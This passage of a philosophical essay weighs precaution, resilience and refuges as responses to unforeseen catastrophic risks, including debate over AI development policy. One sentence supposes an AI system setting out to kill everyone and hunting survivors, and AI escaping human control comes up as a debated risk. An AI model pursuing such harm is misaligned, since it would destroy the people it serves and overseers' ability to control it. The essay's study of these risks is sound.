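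Taleb and colleagues distrusted remedies that add something new, because these can create new dangers. They preferred to remove the source of a threat or to put up barriers that stop harm from spreading. By that standard, Bostrom's worldwide surveillance system would also be suspect, because it adds something new.

### When nobody can calculate the danger

In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, Read claimed that incalculable dangers call for more caution than calculable ones. If climate models are unreliable, warming could turn out milder than they predict or far worse, with no clear limit on how much worse. Read therefore concluded that unreliable models give governments more reason to act, while people who doubt the models often conclude that governments should wait for better science.

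The argument depends on the benefit being fairly small and the possible loss being open-ended, as Read himself specified. Even then it can't be a general rule, because a well-measured one-in-ten chance of extinction would deserve more caution than a vague worry about a new refrigerant. And if the technology might itself prevent a catastrophe, the possible benefit is open-ended too, and ignorance is no reason to prefer either waiting or going ahead.

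Read also proposed a second-order rule that people should act now to reduce how often they face dangerous uncertainty later. He wanted long, closed testing of anything that could spread like an epidemic, such as modified organisms, and a slow, small-scale introduction of other products that might do harm in large quantities. As an example, he wrote that if manufacturers had used bromine instead of CFCs in refrigeration, the damage to the ozone layer would have come too fast for anyone to prevent, because new substances go into use across the world so quickly.

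This rule suits unforeseen dangers better than his claim about calculation does. A slow start limits the damage whatever its cause, and it gives people time to notice that something is wrong. The rule fails if the danger appears only at full scale or the first use is fatal.

### Choosing by the worst case

Choosing by the worst case, as the maximin rule does, is usually too timid. It would turn down a large and nearly certain gain to avoid a slightly worse outcome that hardly ever happens. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore proposed using it only under certain conditions, adapted from John Rawls's theory of justice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four:

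- Nobody can know how likely the possible outcomes are, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
- The people choosing care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Gardiner thought that buying insurance fits these conditions, and that most of the dispute over climate policy is about whether they hold there.

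An unforeseen danger easily meets the condition about likelihoods, since nobody can estimate the chance of something that nobody has described. The condition about gains is much harder to meet, because a new medicine or energy source might save millions of lives, a gain most people would care about. The cautious option must also guarantee a tolerable minimum. It cannot do so when dangers are unknown, because forgoing a technology might leave people exposed to a disaster that it would have prevented.

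The demand for realism is the most awkward one to apply to unforeseen dangers. Hopster notes that philosophers who write about precaution agree on some such demand, which Henry Shue called an "anti-paranoia requirement". Without it, precaution would apply to every fantasy. Read admitted that no formula separates credible threats from mad ones, such as a giant pumpkin bent on revenge, but he thought that people could judge the difference. Following Wittgenstein, he held that a doubt needs grounds, but nobody has specific grounds for fearing a danger they have not thought of.

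Regulators could partly get round this problem by pointing to a class of technology rather than a particular danger. Invasive species have often done harm, for example, so it is realistic to suppose that a new self-spreading organism might too, in some way nobody has yet described. But in such cases people have already partly foreseen the danger, and the argument does not work for a technology with no similar predecessors. Dupuy also objected that people who do not know they are missing something cannot tell whether the conditions for precaution hold.

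Maximin is also unreliable when the list of outcomes is incomplete, as in Hansson's example of the dying lake. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, doubt that Rawls's conditions hold in real policy even when the danger is well known. Rawls imagined a single chooser with two well-defined options, but climate policy has no single chooser, nobody knows in enough detail what a carbon-free world energy system would look like, and the remedies may carry catastrophic risks of their own. Maximin cannot be a reliable guide to dangers that scientists have never considered if it is hard to apply even to one they have studied for decades.

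### Larger harms and weaker evidence

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, defended a more modest principle, about when to take a danger seriously rather than when to forbid something. The more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price borrowed examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency departments accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In both cases, the conclusion that would do more damage if wrong has to meet a higher standard of proof.

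Price was answering a *Nature* editorial that had urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He argued that the journal's editors could not have been certain enough to dismiss it, given that leading AI researchers disagreed with them, though he did not claim that it was likely. He suggested commercial aviation as a very crude upper bound on acceptable risk. Aviation has about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. At that rate, even 1,000 gambles would carry a total chance of ruin of about 0.01 per cent.

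The comparison does not specify what corresponds to a flight. It could be one AI model, one company or one year of development, and the standard is far stricter for some of these than for others. A low bar for deciding which dangers deserve attention also does not determine how to respond to them. In most cases, the sensible response to weak evidence of a huge danger is to look for better evidence. Price's practical advice was to listen to experts who give warnings, which does not help with a danger that no expert has noticed. His principle does count against claims to be sure that no such danger exists.

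### The charge that precaution forbids everything

Sunstein's main objection to the strong principle is that it contradicts itself. He took it to require regulation wherever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. But regulation carries possible risks too. A ban on a pesticide might cause hunger, and a ban on a drug leaves patients untreated. The principle would therefore forbid both the activity and the ban, leaving a regulator who followed it unable to do anything.

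Defenders answer that hardly anyone holds the version he attacked. Most formulations apply only to severe harm, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a collection of case studies in which the dangers of acting and of not acting were far from equal. Taleb and colleagues replied to the related taunt that a cautious person could never cross the road. They wrote that a pedestrian's fatal mistake does not spread to other people and may teach others to be more careful. Read added that staying at home for ever would itself be dangerous.

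These replies succeed when one option threatens ruin and the other does not. They are weaker when the danger is unforeseen, because delay might also lead to ruin if the technology would have stopped a pandemic or an asteroid. Taleb and colleagues gave a partial answer, that nature has a very long record of avoiding total ruin. But the alternative to a new technology is the present industrial civilisation, which has a short record and worldwide connections that they themselves regarded as recent and dangerous. Sunstein's charge therefore still applies when both options could lead to ruin, and the answer to it depends on whether delay lowers the total danger, which economists have tried to model.

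The philosopher Martin Peterson claimed to have proved that every serious version of the precautionary principle conflicts with reasonable conditions on rational choice. His proof assumes a complete list of possible outcomes, so it does not apply to technologies whose dangers have not been foreseen.

Sunstein accepted some forms of precaution. Steigleder and colleagues cite his books *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) and *Averting Catastrophe* (2021) for what they call a catastrophic precautionary principle. Broadly, it says that people should not risk a realistically possible catastrophe under uncertainty if they can avoid it at relatively low cost. This avoids the contradiction because it would not support a costly or dangerous ban. It also excludes most unforeseen dangers, since nobody can show that such a catastrophe is realistically possible or work out what avoiding it would cost.

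### The black hole challenge

Precaution against extinction might also have no stopping point. Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, pointed out that in ordinary cases, such as licensing a drug, regulators stop gathering evidence once deciding matters more than further certainty. If the possible harm is the end of humanity, nothing seems to matter more than certainty. Each such danger would then pull in all the available time and money, like a black hole.

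Munthe compared this to Pascal's wager, in which even a slight chance of eternal torment is an overwhelming reason to practise a religion. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about existential risk, had already rejected the comparison. He argued that rival religions make incompatible demands, that the evidence for existential risks is better than the evidence for hell, and that he wanted only a moderate amount of research. Munthe answered that existential dangers compete with one another too, that any minimum standard of evidence would be arbitrary, and that Häggström needed to justify the moderation itself.

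His challenge is serious for anyone who gives extinction infinite weight, as Taleb and colleagues did, but less serious for someone who treats extinction as a very large finite loss. If the loss is finite, further research on any one danger brings diminishing returns, and at some point the money does more good elsewhere.

Munthe offered two ways out. The first is for society to identify an option that is good enough. He imagined ten options for a new technology, ranging from immediate use, through increasing amounts of research, to a permanent ban. If a middle option is good enough, less precaution is irresponsible and more is hard to justify. The standard would have to be absolute, because the threat of extinction would outweigh everything else in any comparison among the options. Society could then refuse, for example, to give up on clean drinking water to pay for an escape to other stars.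 But Munthe could not say where the standard lies.

He slightly preferred the practical solution of setting end and exit points before starting. He thought that people rarely start vague projects and rarely abandon ambitious ones, so limits set in advance help with both problems, even if they are somewhat arbitrary.

These limits matter even more for unforeseen dangers. Astronomers can finish a survey of large asteroids, but no amount of testing proves that a technology has no unsuspected dangers. A developer who had to rule out every danger could test for ever, so the regulator has to say beforehand which tests are enough. Those will be tests for dangers that somebody has already thought of.

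### Precaution and AI

Philosophers who favour precaution disagree about AI. Price thought that anyone setting aside fears of catastrophe from AI had to meet an extremely high standard. Read was less worried about AI than about the climate, because he expected either deliberate restraint or the collapse of civilisation to stop AI before it became a plausible threat. He added that he would not gamble much on this expectation, which looks weaker now than when he wrote.

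The most direct discussion is *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Vredenburgh's reply to a paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. They assumed that powerful AI would destroy humanity unless something prevented it, and considered four "survival stories": AI hits a technical limit, society bans dangerous systems, the systems turn out to have acceptable goals, or safety measures work perfectly. They thought a ban was more likely to follow an accident than careful reflection.

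Vredenburgh agreed about reflection, because the precautionary principle gives no definite verdict on AI. A slightly more advanced system adds very little danger and may bring large benefits, so the principle probably permits it if regulators judge that step alone. If they judge the whole series of steps together, it probably requires them to stop. The principle does not specify which to judge, and no single step is clearly the one at which to stop. The ruin arithmetic has the same gap, since a 1-in-1,000 chance of ruin may look tolerable once, but taking it 1,000 times gives a 63 per cent chance of ruin, which does not. Steele's *The precautionary principle* treats precaution as advice on how to formulate a decision, with every potential outcome included, but such advice is incomplete without a rule for how many decisions to count as one.

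Taleb and colleagues would judge the whole series of risks together. That seems right for a regulator writing rules for every developer, and legal duties on developers and calls to halt superintelligence both make most sense at that scale. This approach is less useful to a single company, which controls only its own next model and may not slow the others by stopping. Vredenburgh doubted that politicians, who have been short-sighted about climate change, would take the longer view.

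She was not confident that an accident would lead to a ban in time either. Some dangers build up gradually, as when AI spreads through connected institutions and weakens them. She compared this to banking, where decades of deregulation let banks run down their reserves, and no banks failed and prompted stricter rules while they could still borrow from one another. She recommended monitoring and stress tests for such dangers, which central banks have used since the financial crisis. She also objected that a regulator who kept the rules loose in the hope of a useful accident would be treating the victims as mere means. The accident would have to be bad enough to bring about a ban without being a catastrophe itself, and nobody can count on that with a danger they have not identified.

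## The view that the best protection is the capacity to learn and recover

Some writers think it is futile to guard in advance against dangers nobody has imagined, whether by surveillance or by holding back inventions. They would rather make society good at noticing problems, fixing them and learning from them. Their argument starts from the philosopher Karl Popper's claim about prediction. Deutsch, the physicist who rejects Bostrom's urn, has extended it into an argument for faster progress.

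### Why nobody can know that a list of dangers is complete

Popper was attacking the belief, which he found in Marx among others, that history follows laws from which people can foretell its course. By the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he accepted that astronomers can foretell eclipses, but only because the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive. Human society is nothing like that, and its future depends partly on what people have yet to find out. With Deutsch's additions, the argument has five steps:

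1. What people know strongly affects what happens to them.
2. Nobody can know the content of a future discovery, because to know it now would be to have made it already.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the parts of the future that depend on discoveries.
4. New dangers, and the means of dealing with them, often depend on discoveries, so no list of dangers can be complete.
5. Specific precautions work only against dangers on the list. Against the rest, people can rely only on general knowledge and wealth, which they can turn to many uses.

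In *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with the podcaster Joe Walker, Deutsch gave the example of someone trying in 1900 to forecast how people would produce energy. Scientists had only just discovered radioactivity and did not know it could be a source of power. Even a forecaster who had heard about nuclear power would have been wrong, because he would have expected it to replace fossil fuels and prevent global warming. He could not have known that an environmental movement would turn people against it.

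The argument allows some forecasting. Deutsch accepts predictions that rest on a good explanation, such as the prediction that human activity will go on changing the atmosphere. The argument shows that nobody can know a list of dangers to be complete, but it doesn't show that the list is missing a catastrophe, because future discoveries might bring only minor hazards.

Deutsch (2005), in *Slightly expanded version of the talk I gave at the TEDGlobal Conference*, said that no precaution can avoid a problem that nobody foresees, and that survival therefore depends on the ability to put things right. He compared this to medicine, which would achieve little if doctors gave up looking for cures and only taught people how to avoid being punched. His conclusion about precautions goes too far, because introducing a product slowly, as Read proposed, limits the damage from an effect that nobody foresaw.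 Popper himself favoured something similar in politics. He wanted governments to pursue one specific goal at a time, so that they could spot and correct the unintended effects of a reform.

Deutsch thinks fundamental science protects better than research with a particular purpose, because people can apply it to problems they do not yet have. One example is asteroid defence. Astronomers can now detect many asteroids, and engineers have studied how to deflect them, but he told Walker these defences would not stop one that came from an unexpected direction or moved faster than expected. He wanted people at least to acquire the knowledge needed to build a fleet of nuclear-powered spacecraft.

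### Deutsch's reply to the urn

According to Deutsch, the urn misrepresents invention because every white ball people draw also reduces the number of black ones. A country that learns to make vaccines quickly, for example, has less to fear from viruses that might once have destroyed it.

As with the repeated gambles that Taleb and colleagues described, the long-run risk depends on how fast the danger shrinks. Suppose the first draw carries a 1 per cent chance of a black ball. The chance of ever drawing one is a little under 10 per cent if each safe draw reduces the chance on the next by a tenth, but about 63 per cent if each safe draw reduces it by only a hundredth.

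Deutsch gave no estimate of the rate, and some of his own remarks suggest that discoveries can also add black balls. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he said that a fundamental discovery picks low-hanging fruit but also creates new fruit trees. Nobody could have worked on quantum computers before both computers and quantum theory existed. In terms of the urn, a white ball can add new balls, and some of those could be black. He also accepted that a country now needs a much smaller share of its wealth to build nuclear weapons than in 1944, and that this trend will continue, which is very close to Bostrom's worry. He answered that nuclear weapons in the right hands deter attackers and so give civilisation decades to deal with hostile states.

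He also argued from history, telling Walker that at least six human species could create knowledge and all but one are extinct. Every earlier civilisation has perished too. He argued that a little more knowledge of hygiene, farming or irrigation would have saved them, and that none died from too much science. He concluded that if people must think in terms of an urn, they should draw from it faster. He added that a few people might work on destroying civilisation, but many more could work on countermeasures.

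Deutsch accepts that success is uncertain. He conceded to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the next ball could be black, though he said every argument that it will be black is fallacious. He is also open to some restraint. When Patel asked about experiments that make viruses more dangerous, Deutsch said it would be reasonable in principle to make laboratories more secure before continuing. He called this a matter of scheduling, of deciding which knowledge people need first. Bostrom's advice to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones is also about scheduling, so the two are closer in practice than their disagreement about the urn suggests.

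Ord and Deutsch disagree more about probability. When Walker asked about Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe within a century, Deutsch rejected all such figures. He accepts probabilities only when they come from a good explanation of a physical process. He said astronomers can calculate the chance of a collision with an object from the asteroid belt, but not with one from beyond the solar system. In his view, civilisation's survival depends on whether people create the right knowledge in time, and that is not a matter of chance.

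In his dialogue with the psychologist Steven Pinker, he added that anyone who admits to even a one-in-a-million chance of doom has lost the argument, because the other side will say that the loss is infinite and justifies any sacrifice. Like Munthe's black hole challenge, this objection applies only to people who treat the loss as infinite. Refusing to give odds also doesn't remove the need for them, because a government that builds spacecraft to stop asteroids instead of stockpiling vaccines has judged which threat matters more, even if nobody writes down a number.

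### Mistakes that allow no second attempt

Deutsch's historical evidence has little bearing on mistakes that people can make only once. The lost civilisations had no technology that could destroy the world, so it is unsurprising that science destroyed none of them. They also had neighbours and successors who could learn from their failure, whereas today's civilisation is connected worldwide and has no outsiders to take over from it. If an earlier invention had killed everybody, nobody would be here to write the history, so the absence of such an invention from the record is weak evidence that none is possible.

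The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, used a thought experiment to show how misleading a safe past can be. He imagined a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin coat of magnesium oxide. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But if somebody makes a little oxygen and an intense spark, the magnesium catches fire. It burns hot enough to break down the carbon dioxide, which releases more oxygen, and the fire spreads across the planet. Such a fire seems impossible until the inhabitants understand a great deal of chemistry, and by then anyone can start one.

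Nielsen's example shows that knowledge can make a catastrophe possible, with no earlier and smaller fires to learn from, although the inhabitants would also learn from better chemistry that they should be careful. It does not show that Earth has a hidden danger of this kind. Nielsen also argued that people could create dangers that nature has never produced. Molecules can combine in so many ways that billions of years of chance have tried only a tiny fraction of them, but a person who understands the chemistry can go straight to a dangerous one. Nature's long record of survival is therefore less reassuring about deliberate research than about natural accidents.

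Deutsch told Patel that people could not end civilisation with present technology even if they tried. He said they could cause vast suffering, but some people would survive and resolve never to do it again. That may be true, but the dispute is about inventions that do not exist yet.

In *The Bright Side*, an extract from Deutsch's 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, a condemned prisoner wins a reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to talk within a year. The prisoner reasons that a lot can happen in a year: the king might die, he might die himself, or the horse might talk. Deutsch adds that the prisoner might also escape or learn a convincing conjuring trick, and admires him for leaving room for ideas he has not yet had. But the plan works only because the king gives him a year, and an unforeseen danger might not leave people that long. Deutsch recognises that time matters, since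 he says that people fail because they "did not know enough, in time", but his argument gives no reason to expect that they will have enough time.

### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), reached a similar position by studying how governments regulate hazards. He contrasted *anticipation*, in which a central authority tries to predict dangers and prevent them before they do damage, for example by forbidding the sale of a drug, with *resilience*, in which people cope with dangers once they have appeared and learn to recover from them. An industry that can quickly develop drugs for new diseases is resilient.

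Wildavsky mainly opposed what he called "trial without error", meaning rules under which nobody may try anything until they can guarantee that it will do no harm. People discover both harms and benefits largely by trying things, so regulators who prevent trials also prevent learning. He therefore thought that regulators should look for a net benefit rather than an absence of harm. He was already arguing that taking no risks is the greatest risk of all when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania broke down in 1979. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written within days of the accident, Wildavsky (1979) denied that the accident had proved him wrong.

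*Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, by the sociologist James Short (1990), reviewed the principles behind this view, which hold that nobody can be certain of safety in advance and that the same acts and objects bring both safety and harm. Wildavsky added a "rule of sacrifice", which says that the stability of a whole depends on letting its parts take risks and sometimes fail. A market stays healthy because bad firms go bankrupt, and a backup protects a machine as long as it does not fail for the same reason as the original.

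The rule of sacrifice supports resilience against local harm, but it does not apply when the harm can spread everywhere. If one laboratory's mistake could kill everyone, no one would be left to learn from it. Tight connections between systems, such as those that worried Manheim, also weaken the rule because they let local harm spread.

Wildavsky allowed exceptions. By Short's account, he preferred anticipation where people can both predict what will happen and know what to do about it. If either is missing, he wanted more resilience, because preventive measures may then do more harm than good. Ten years earlier, *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) had described another exception. If the slightest error could spread through the system and cause a catastrophe, people "would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover".

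These exceptions conflict when a danger is both unforeseen and irreversible. Wildavsky usually advises relying on resilience when a danger cannot be predicted, but he favours anticipation when recovery would be impossible. His work does not resolve this conflict, and perhaps nothing can. The best available course may be to keep harms small enough to recover from, even when nobody knows what they will be.

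His evidence concerns recoverable harms. He observed that life has become safer even though new hazards have appeared steadily, and inferred that the safety benefits of new things outweigh their dangers. Short replied that much of the improvement came from governments that monitored public health, which is a form of anticipation. He also objected that damage to the biosphere might be approaching a point beyond which it could not recover. A long run of improvement is poor evidence about such a danger, because average safety stays high until the threshold is crossed.

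Wildavsky also argued that richer societies are safer because they can afford better food, housing and medicine and have more to spare in an emergency. Katzman (1988), in a review of *Searching for Safety*, agreed that this was true on average but doubted that every increase in wealth helped. Utah was poorer than Nevada, yet its people lived much longer. He thought that a general capacity to respond might be more cost-effective for unfamiliar technologies, whose consequences are hard to anticipate. But he granted that nobody could prove the pessimists wrong about nuclear weapons, engineered microbes or the gases that damage the ozone layer.

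The safety engineers Ale, Hartford and Slater (2019) pointed out in *Variability* that people can learn from an error only after it has happened, and that it may be fatal. They also feared that people who trust in their ability to cope will spend less on prevention. Being able to rebuild a collapsed bridge makes a society resilient in one sense, but it does not make it acceptable to build bridges that are likely to collapse.

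### Resilience policies for AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied this approach to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the world because organisations are slow to adopt new tools and reorganise their work around them. If AI spreads as slowly, people will have time to notice harms and adapt.

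Narayanan and Kapoor therefore preferred resilience over nonproliferation, which would keep powerful models in the hands of a few companies. They thought this concentration would create single points of failure and leave society less practised at defending itself. They recommended measures useful in many possible futures, such as reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and helping defenders to use AI. Much of the protection against misuse would lie outside the models. Email filters, for example, can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it. Narayanan and Kapoor regarded catastrophe from AI that escapes human control as speculative, and wanted governments to reduce the uncertainty before considering drastic measures.

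Many of these measures would help against harms that nobody has predicted. An incident-reporting system, for example, can collect reports of problems its designers did not expect. But the case for relying on such measures depends on change being gradual. In a November 2025 article written with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly overtakes human abilities, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. Their disagreement with the forecasters is thus largely about timing, and resilience is a much weaker policy if the forecasters are right.

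In his dialogue with Pinker, Deutsch had given another reason to expect a gradual pace. An AI would have to do experiments to improve its own hardware, and these take time however fast it thinks. This limits progress in chips more than in software, where many experiments run on computers and can be automated.

In his essay *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, which means selectively speeding up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, preferably ones that don't hand power to a central authority. His examples included better air filtration, early detection of new pathogens and more secure software. Some of these would work against unknown dangers of a familiar kind. Clean indoor air hinders any airborne germ, including one nobody has described, but it does nothing about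 a danger that spreads in some other way.

Nielsen saw considerable overlap between this programme and Bostrom's principle of differential technological development. He thought both men had left unsolved the problem of how to make protection profitable. Safety benefits people who have not paid for it, so markets tend to supply too little. As one remedy, he suggested taxing AI companies for the harm their products cause. Such a tax could cover harms as they were discovered, but it would not make anyone pay in advance for a danger nobody had identified.

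Buterin, an advocate of decentralisation, later conceded that defensive technology might not be enough. In January 2025 he proposed legal liability for harm from AI and, if that proved too weak, a mechanism for cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. Such a pause could give people time to learn, provided that somebody recognised the danger early enough to use the mechanism.

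### Preparing for any cause of extinction

Other researchers accept that a single mistake could threaten everyone and have looked for protection that works whatever the cause. The philosopher Karim Jebari, in *Existential Risks* (2015), argued that neither decision theory with a fixed list of outcomes nor ordinary risk analysis can deal with unforeseen causes of extinction. He drew instead on engineering, where designers add safety barriers that can hold even if something fails in a way they did not expect. He proposed protecting humanity with isolated, self-sufficient underground refuges that are always occupied, because an unforeseen danger may leave no time to get inside.

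A refuge is meant to keep a collapse from becoming an extinction, not to prevent the collapse. It succeeds only if the people inside can later live outside and rebuild, which would require tools, seeds, skills and enough unrelated people to start a healthy population. In *How Much Could Refuges Help Us Recover from a Global Catastrophe?* (2015), Nick Beckstead doubted that new refuges would add much. Submarine crews, people in government bunkers and isolated communities already provide some protection, and relatively few disasters would kill all of them while sparing a purpose-built shelter. His argument is persuasive for known disasters but harder to judge for unknown ones, because nobody can say how many of those only people in a purpose-built shelter would survive.

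Refuges are the last of three layers of defence in a model by Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg, who published *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* in 2020. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from spreading across the world, and resilience keeps a worldwide catastrophe from killing everyone. Extinction requires all three to fail, so its probability is a product:

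P(extinction) = P(it starts) × P(it becomes global, if it starts) × P(it kills everyone, if it becomes global)

Suppose these probabilities are 10, 20 and 5 per cent. The chance of extinction is then 0.1 per cent, and halving any one of them would reduce it to 0.05 per cent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concluded that society should strengthen every layer, since early improvements to a neglected layer may take relatively few resources.

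The model helps with unforeseen dangers because its layers require different amounts of knowledge. Prevention usually requires someone to have identified the danger. An effective response requires people to notice that something is going wrong, while an occupied refuge may protect its inhabitants before anyone outside understands the problem. The last two figures are conditional, though, and a single feature of a danger can raise both. A disease that spreads for months without symptoms would prevent an early response and might also enter a refuge with a new crew.

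Food is a simpler case, because very different disasters could ruin harvests in the same way. A nuclear war, a huge volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact could each fill the upper atmosphere with particles that block sunlight for years. In *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014), David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce considered foods that people could still produce, such as mushrooms grown on dead wood, bacteria fed on natural gas and sugar extracted from plant fibre. Later work by Denkenberger and others added seaweed and relocating cold-tolerant crops. Such plans would apply to any disaster that blocks sunlight, including one that nobody has thought of.

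Losing industry would call for different preparations. A severe solar storm, or a pandemic that kept essential workers at home, might cut off electricity, fuel and fertiliser without reducing sunlight. Farmers would need hand tools, draught animals and ways of keeping soil fertile without factories. Foods that depend on natural gas or chemical factories would be of little use. If sunlight and industry were lost together, far fewer options would remain. Preparing for effects instead of causes shortens the list of things to plan for, but planners still have to think of the effects in advance.

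Some threats would defeat both refuges and food stores. A physics disaster that destroyed the planet would leave nowhere to shelter. If the air or soil became poisonous, the damage could outlast any stockpile, so a refuge might have to produce everything it needed indefinitely. Stored food would not help people living under a permanent tyranny if they were already well fed. Refuges would also offer little safety from a human group or AI system that meant to kill everyone and went looking for survivors. Thick walls and distance can protect people from radiation or disease, but such an attacker could find the entrance, cut off supplies or wait for people to come out.

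## The view that an undescribed danger should not guide policy

Advocates of surveillance, precaution and resilience disagree about the remedy, but all of them think dangers that nobody can describe should influence what people do now. Sceptics reject this, arguing that acting and not acting both carry unknown dangers, that nobody can test a claim about a danger whose mechanism is unspecified, and that a large conclusion should not rest on a small, made-up probability. Some of the philosophers who developed these arguments still take the risk of catastrophe seriously.

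### Unknown dangers on both sides

A government deciding whether to allow a new technology faces the possibility that it will cause a catastrophe nobody has imagined. Doing without the technology might also lead to such a catastrophe, perhaps one that the technology would have prevented. If nobody can describe either disaster, nobody has grounds for thinking one more likely than the other. The two possibilities therefore cancel out, and the government should base its decision on the effects it can foresee.

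Hansson, who devised the example of the dying lake, looked at when this kind of cancelling is legitimate. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, an article about nanotechnology, discussed "mere possibility arguments", which infer that nobody should do something because it *can* lead to a terrible result. People can invent any number of these, since almost any action might start a quarrel that ends in war. He therefore proposed two tests:

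- *Alternative effects.* The argument fails if the same action could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters as much. Tiny devices that carry drugs to a diseased organ might turn out to be toxic after years of use, but they might also cure people better than existing treatments do.
- *Alternative causes.* The argument fails if the bad result is just as plausible without the action. Critics feared a "nano divide" between people with and without nanotechnology, but any useful invention could create such a divide, including whatever received the money instead.

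A warning of "some unforeseen catastrophe" seems to fail both tests, because anyone can attach it to any technology and equally to going without it. But Hansson thought some mere possibilities should be taken seriously. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol and puts it to his head for fun, he should listen to someone who says it could be loaded, even though nobody has any reason to think it is. He loses almost nothing by putting the pistol down, which is rarely true of giving up a technology.

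### When ignorance cancels out

Philosophers discuss the same reasoning as "cluelessness". James Lenman argued in 2000 that people can foresee almost none of the long-run effects of their actions, and that this is fatal to moral theories that judge actions by their consequences. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, replied with the example of helping an old woman across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which affects who meets whom and eventually which children they conceive. The effects of those children's lives will far outweigh the benefit of helping the woman cross safely.

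The good and bad side effects don't balance out. If each of *n* effects is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total will be, on average, about 0.8 × √*n* units from zero. That is 80 units after 10,000 effects and 800 after a million. Greaves accepted that nobody can be much more than 50 per cent confident that helping the woman will turn out for the best.

The *expected* values do cancel, because they count each possible result in proportion to its probability. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. Someone who gives each story a probability *p*, and counts the dictator as a loss of *D*, has an expected loss of *pD* whether or not they help her, so the difference is zero however large *D* is.

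This relies on a principle of indifference, under which people give equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence doesn't favour any of them. Lenman rejected the principle, and an unrestricted version does lead to contradictions. For example, the chance that a book of unknown colour is red is a half if the options are "red" and "not red", but much lower if the options are all the colours. Greaves answered that some restricted version must be right, since medical statistics depend on similar assumptions. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, thought that nobody could defend the principle independently but that practical reasoning could not do without it.

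Greaves thought that cancelling fails in some cases, which she called complex cluelessness. In these cases, people have some reasons to expect that the unforeseeable effects of one option will tend to be better, some reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example was a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this change does good and that it does harm. Those arguments are not symmetrical, so nothing justifies treating them as equal.

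Most decisions about powerful new technologies seem to be of this complex kind. Nielsen worried that chemists can go straight to dangerous molecules that nature has never tried, while Deutsch argued that general knowledge is the best defence against problems nobody expects. These arguments aren't opposites of each other, so a government can't assume that the unknown dangers on each side cancel out. The symmetry argument therefore fails as a general rule, but this doesn't establish a case for caution, because the unknown dangers could be greater on either side.

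*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make cluelessness a worse problem than Greaves believed. She pointed out that decisions about wars, taxes and careers have the same complex structure, and most people make them without feeling paralysed.

### What could break the symmetry

One common reply is that extinction ends any chance to correct mistakes, while giving up a benefit usually doesn't. A government that delays a technology can allow it next year, but nobody can recall an organism that has spread around the world. This is a good answer to anyone who weighs a catastrophe against ordinary lost benefits, but it is less effective against the symmetry argument, which weighs one catastrophe against another, since people may also go extinct because they lack a technology.

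The irreversibility of extinction is still a reason for a short delay. Suppose that going without a technology for a century would bring a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction, spread evenly over the century, and that releasing it would bring the same chance at once. A one-year delay then carries an extinction risk of about 1 in 100,000, and it is worthwhile if it gives people even a modest chance of discovering that the technology is dangerous. However, the risk adds up if the delay is repeated, and it is hard to know what to look for without a description of the danger.

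Considering the kind of process involved may also break the symmetry. Greaves counts even extremely unlikely effects as "foreseeable" if people have reason to think their choice makes those effects more or less likely, whether or not anyone knows the mechanism. Hansson (2011), in *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies*, applied his two symmetry tests and then judged the surviving arguments by whether the technology is new, whether its effects are limited in space and time, and whether it interferes with complex systems. Taleb and colleagues similarly test whether harm could spread everywhere.

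Releasing a newly designed microbe that can reproduce in the wild has all of Hansson's features, while keeping it in the laboratory has none. Release is therefore more likely to cause a worldwide disaster that nobody can describe in advance. This seems to be the best answer to the symmetry argument, but it applies to only some technologies. It also doesn't show how much more likely the disaster is, so it can't settle whether to give up a microbe that might end a famine.

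### A danger that makes no predictions

A scientific theory normally rules something out, so observations can count against it. The claim that an invention might someday cause a disaster of some unknown kind rules out nothing, because the disaster could still come after a century of safety.

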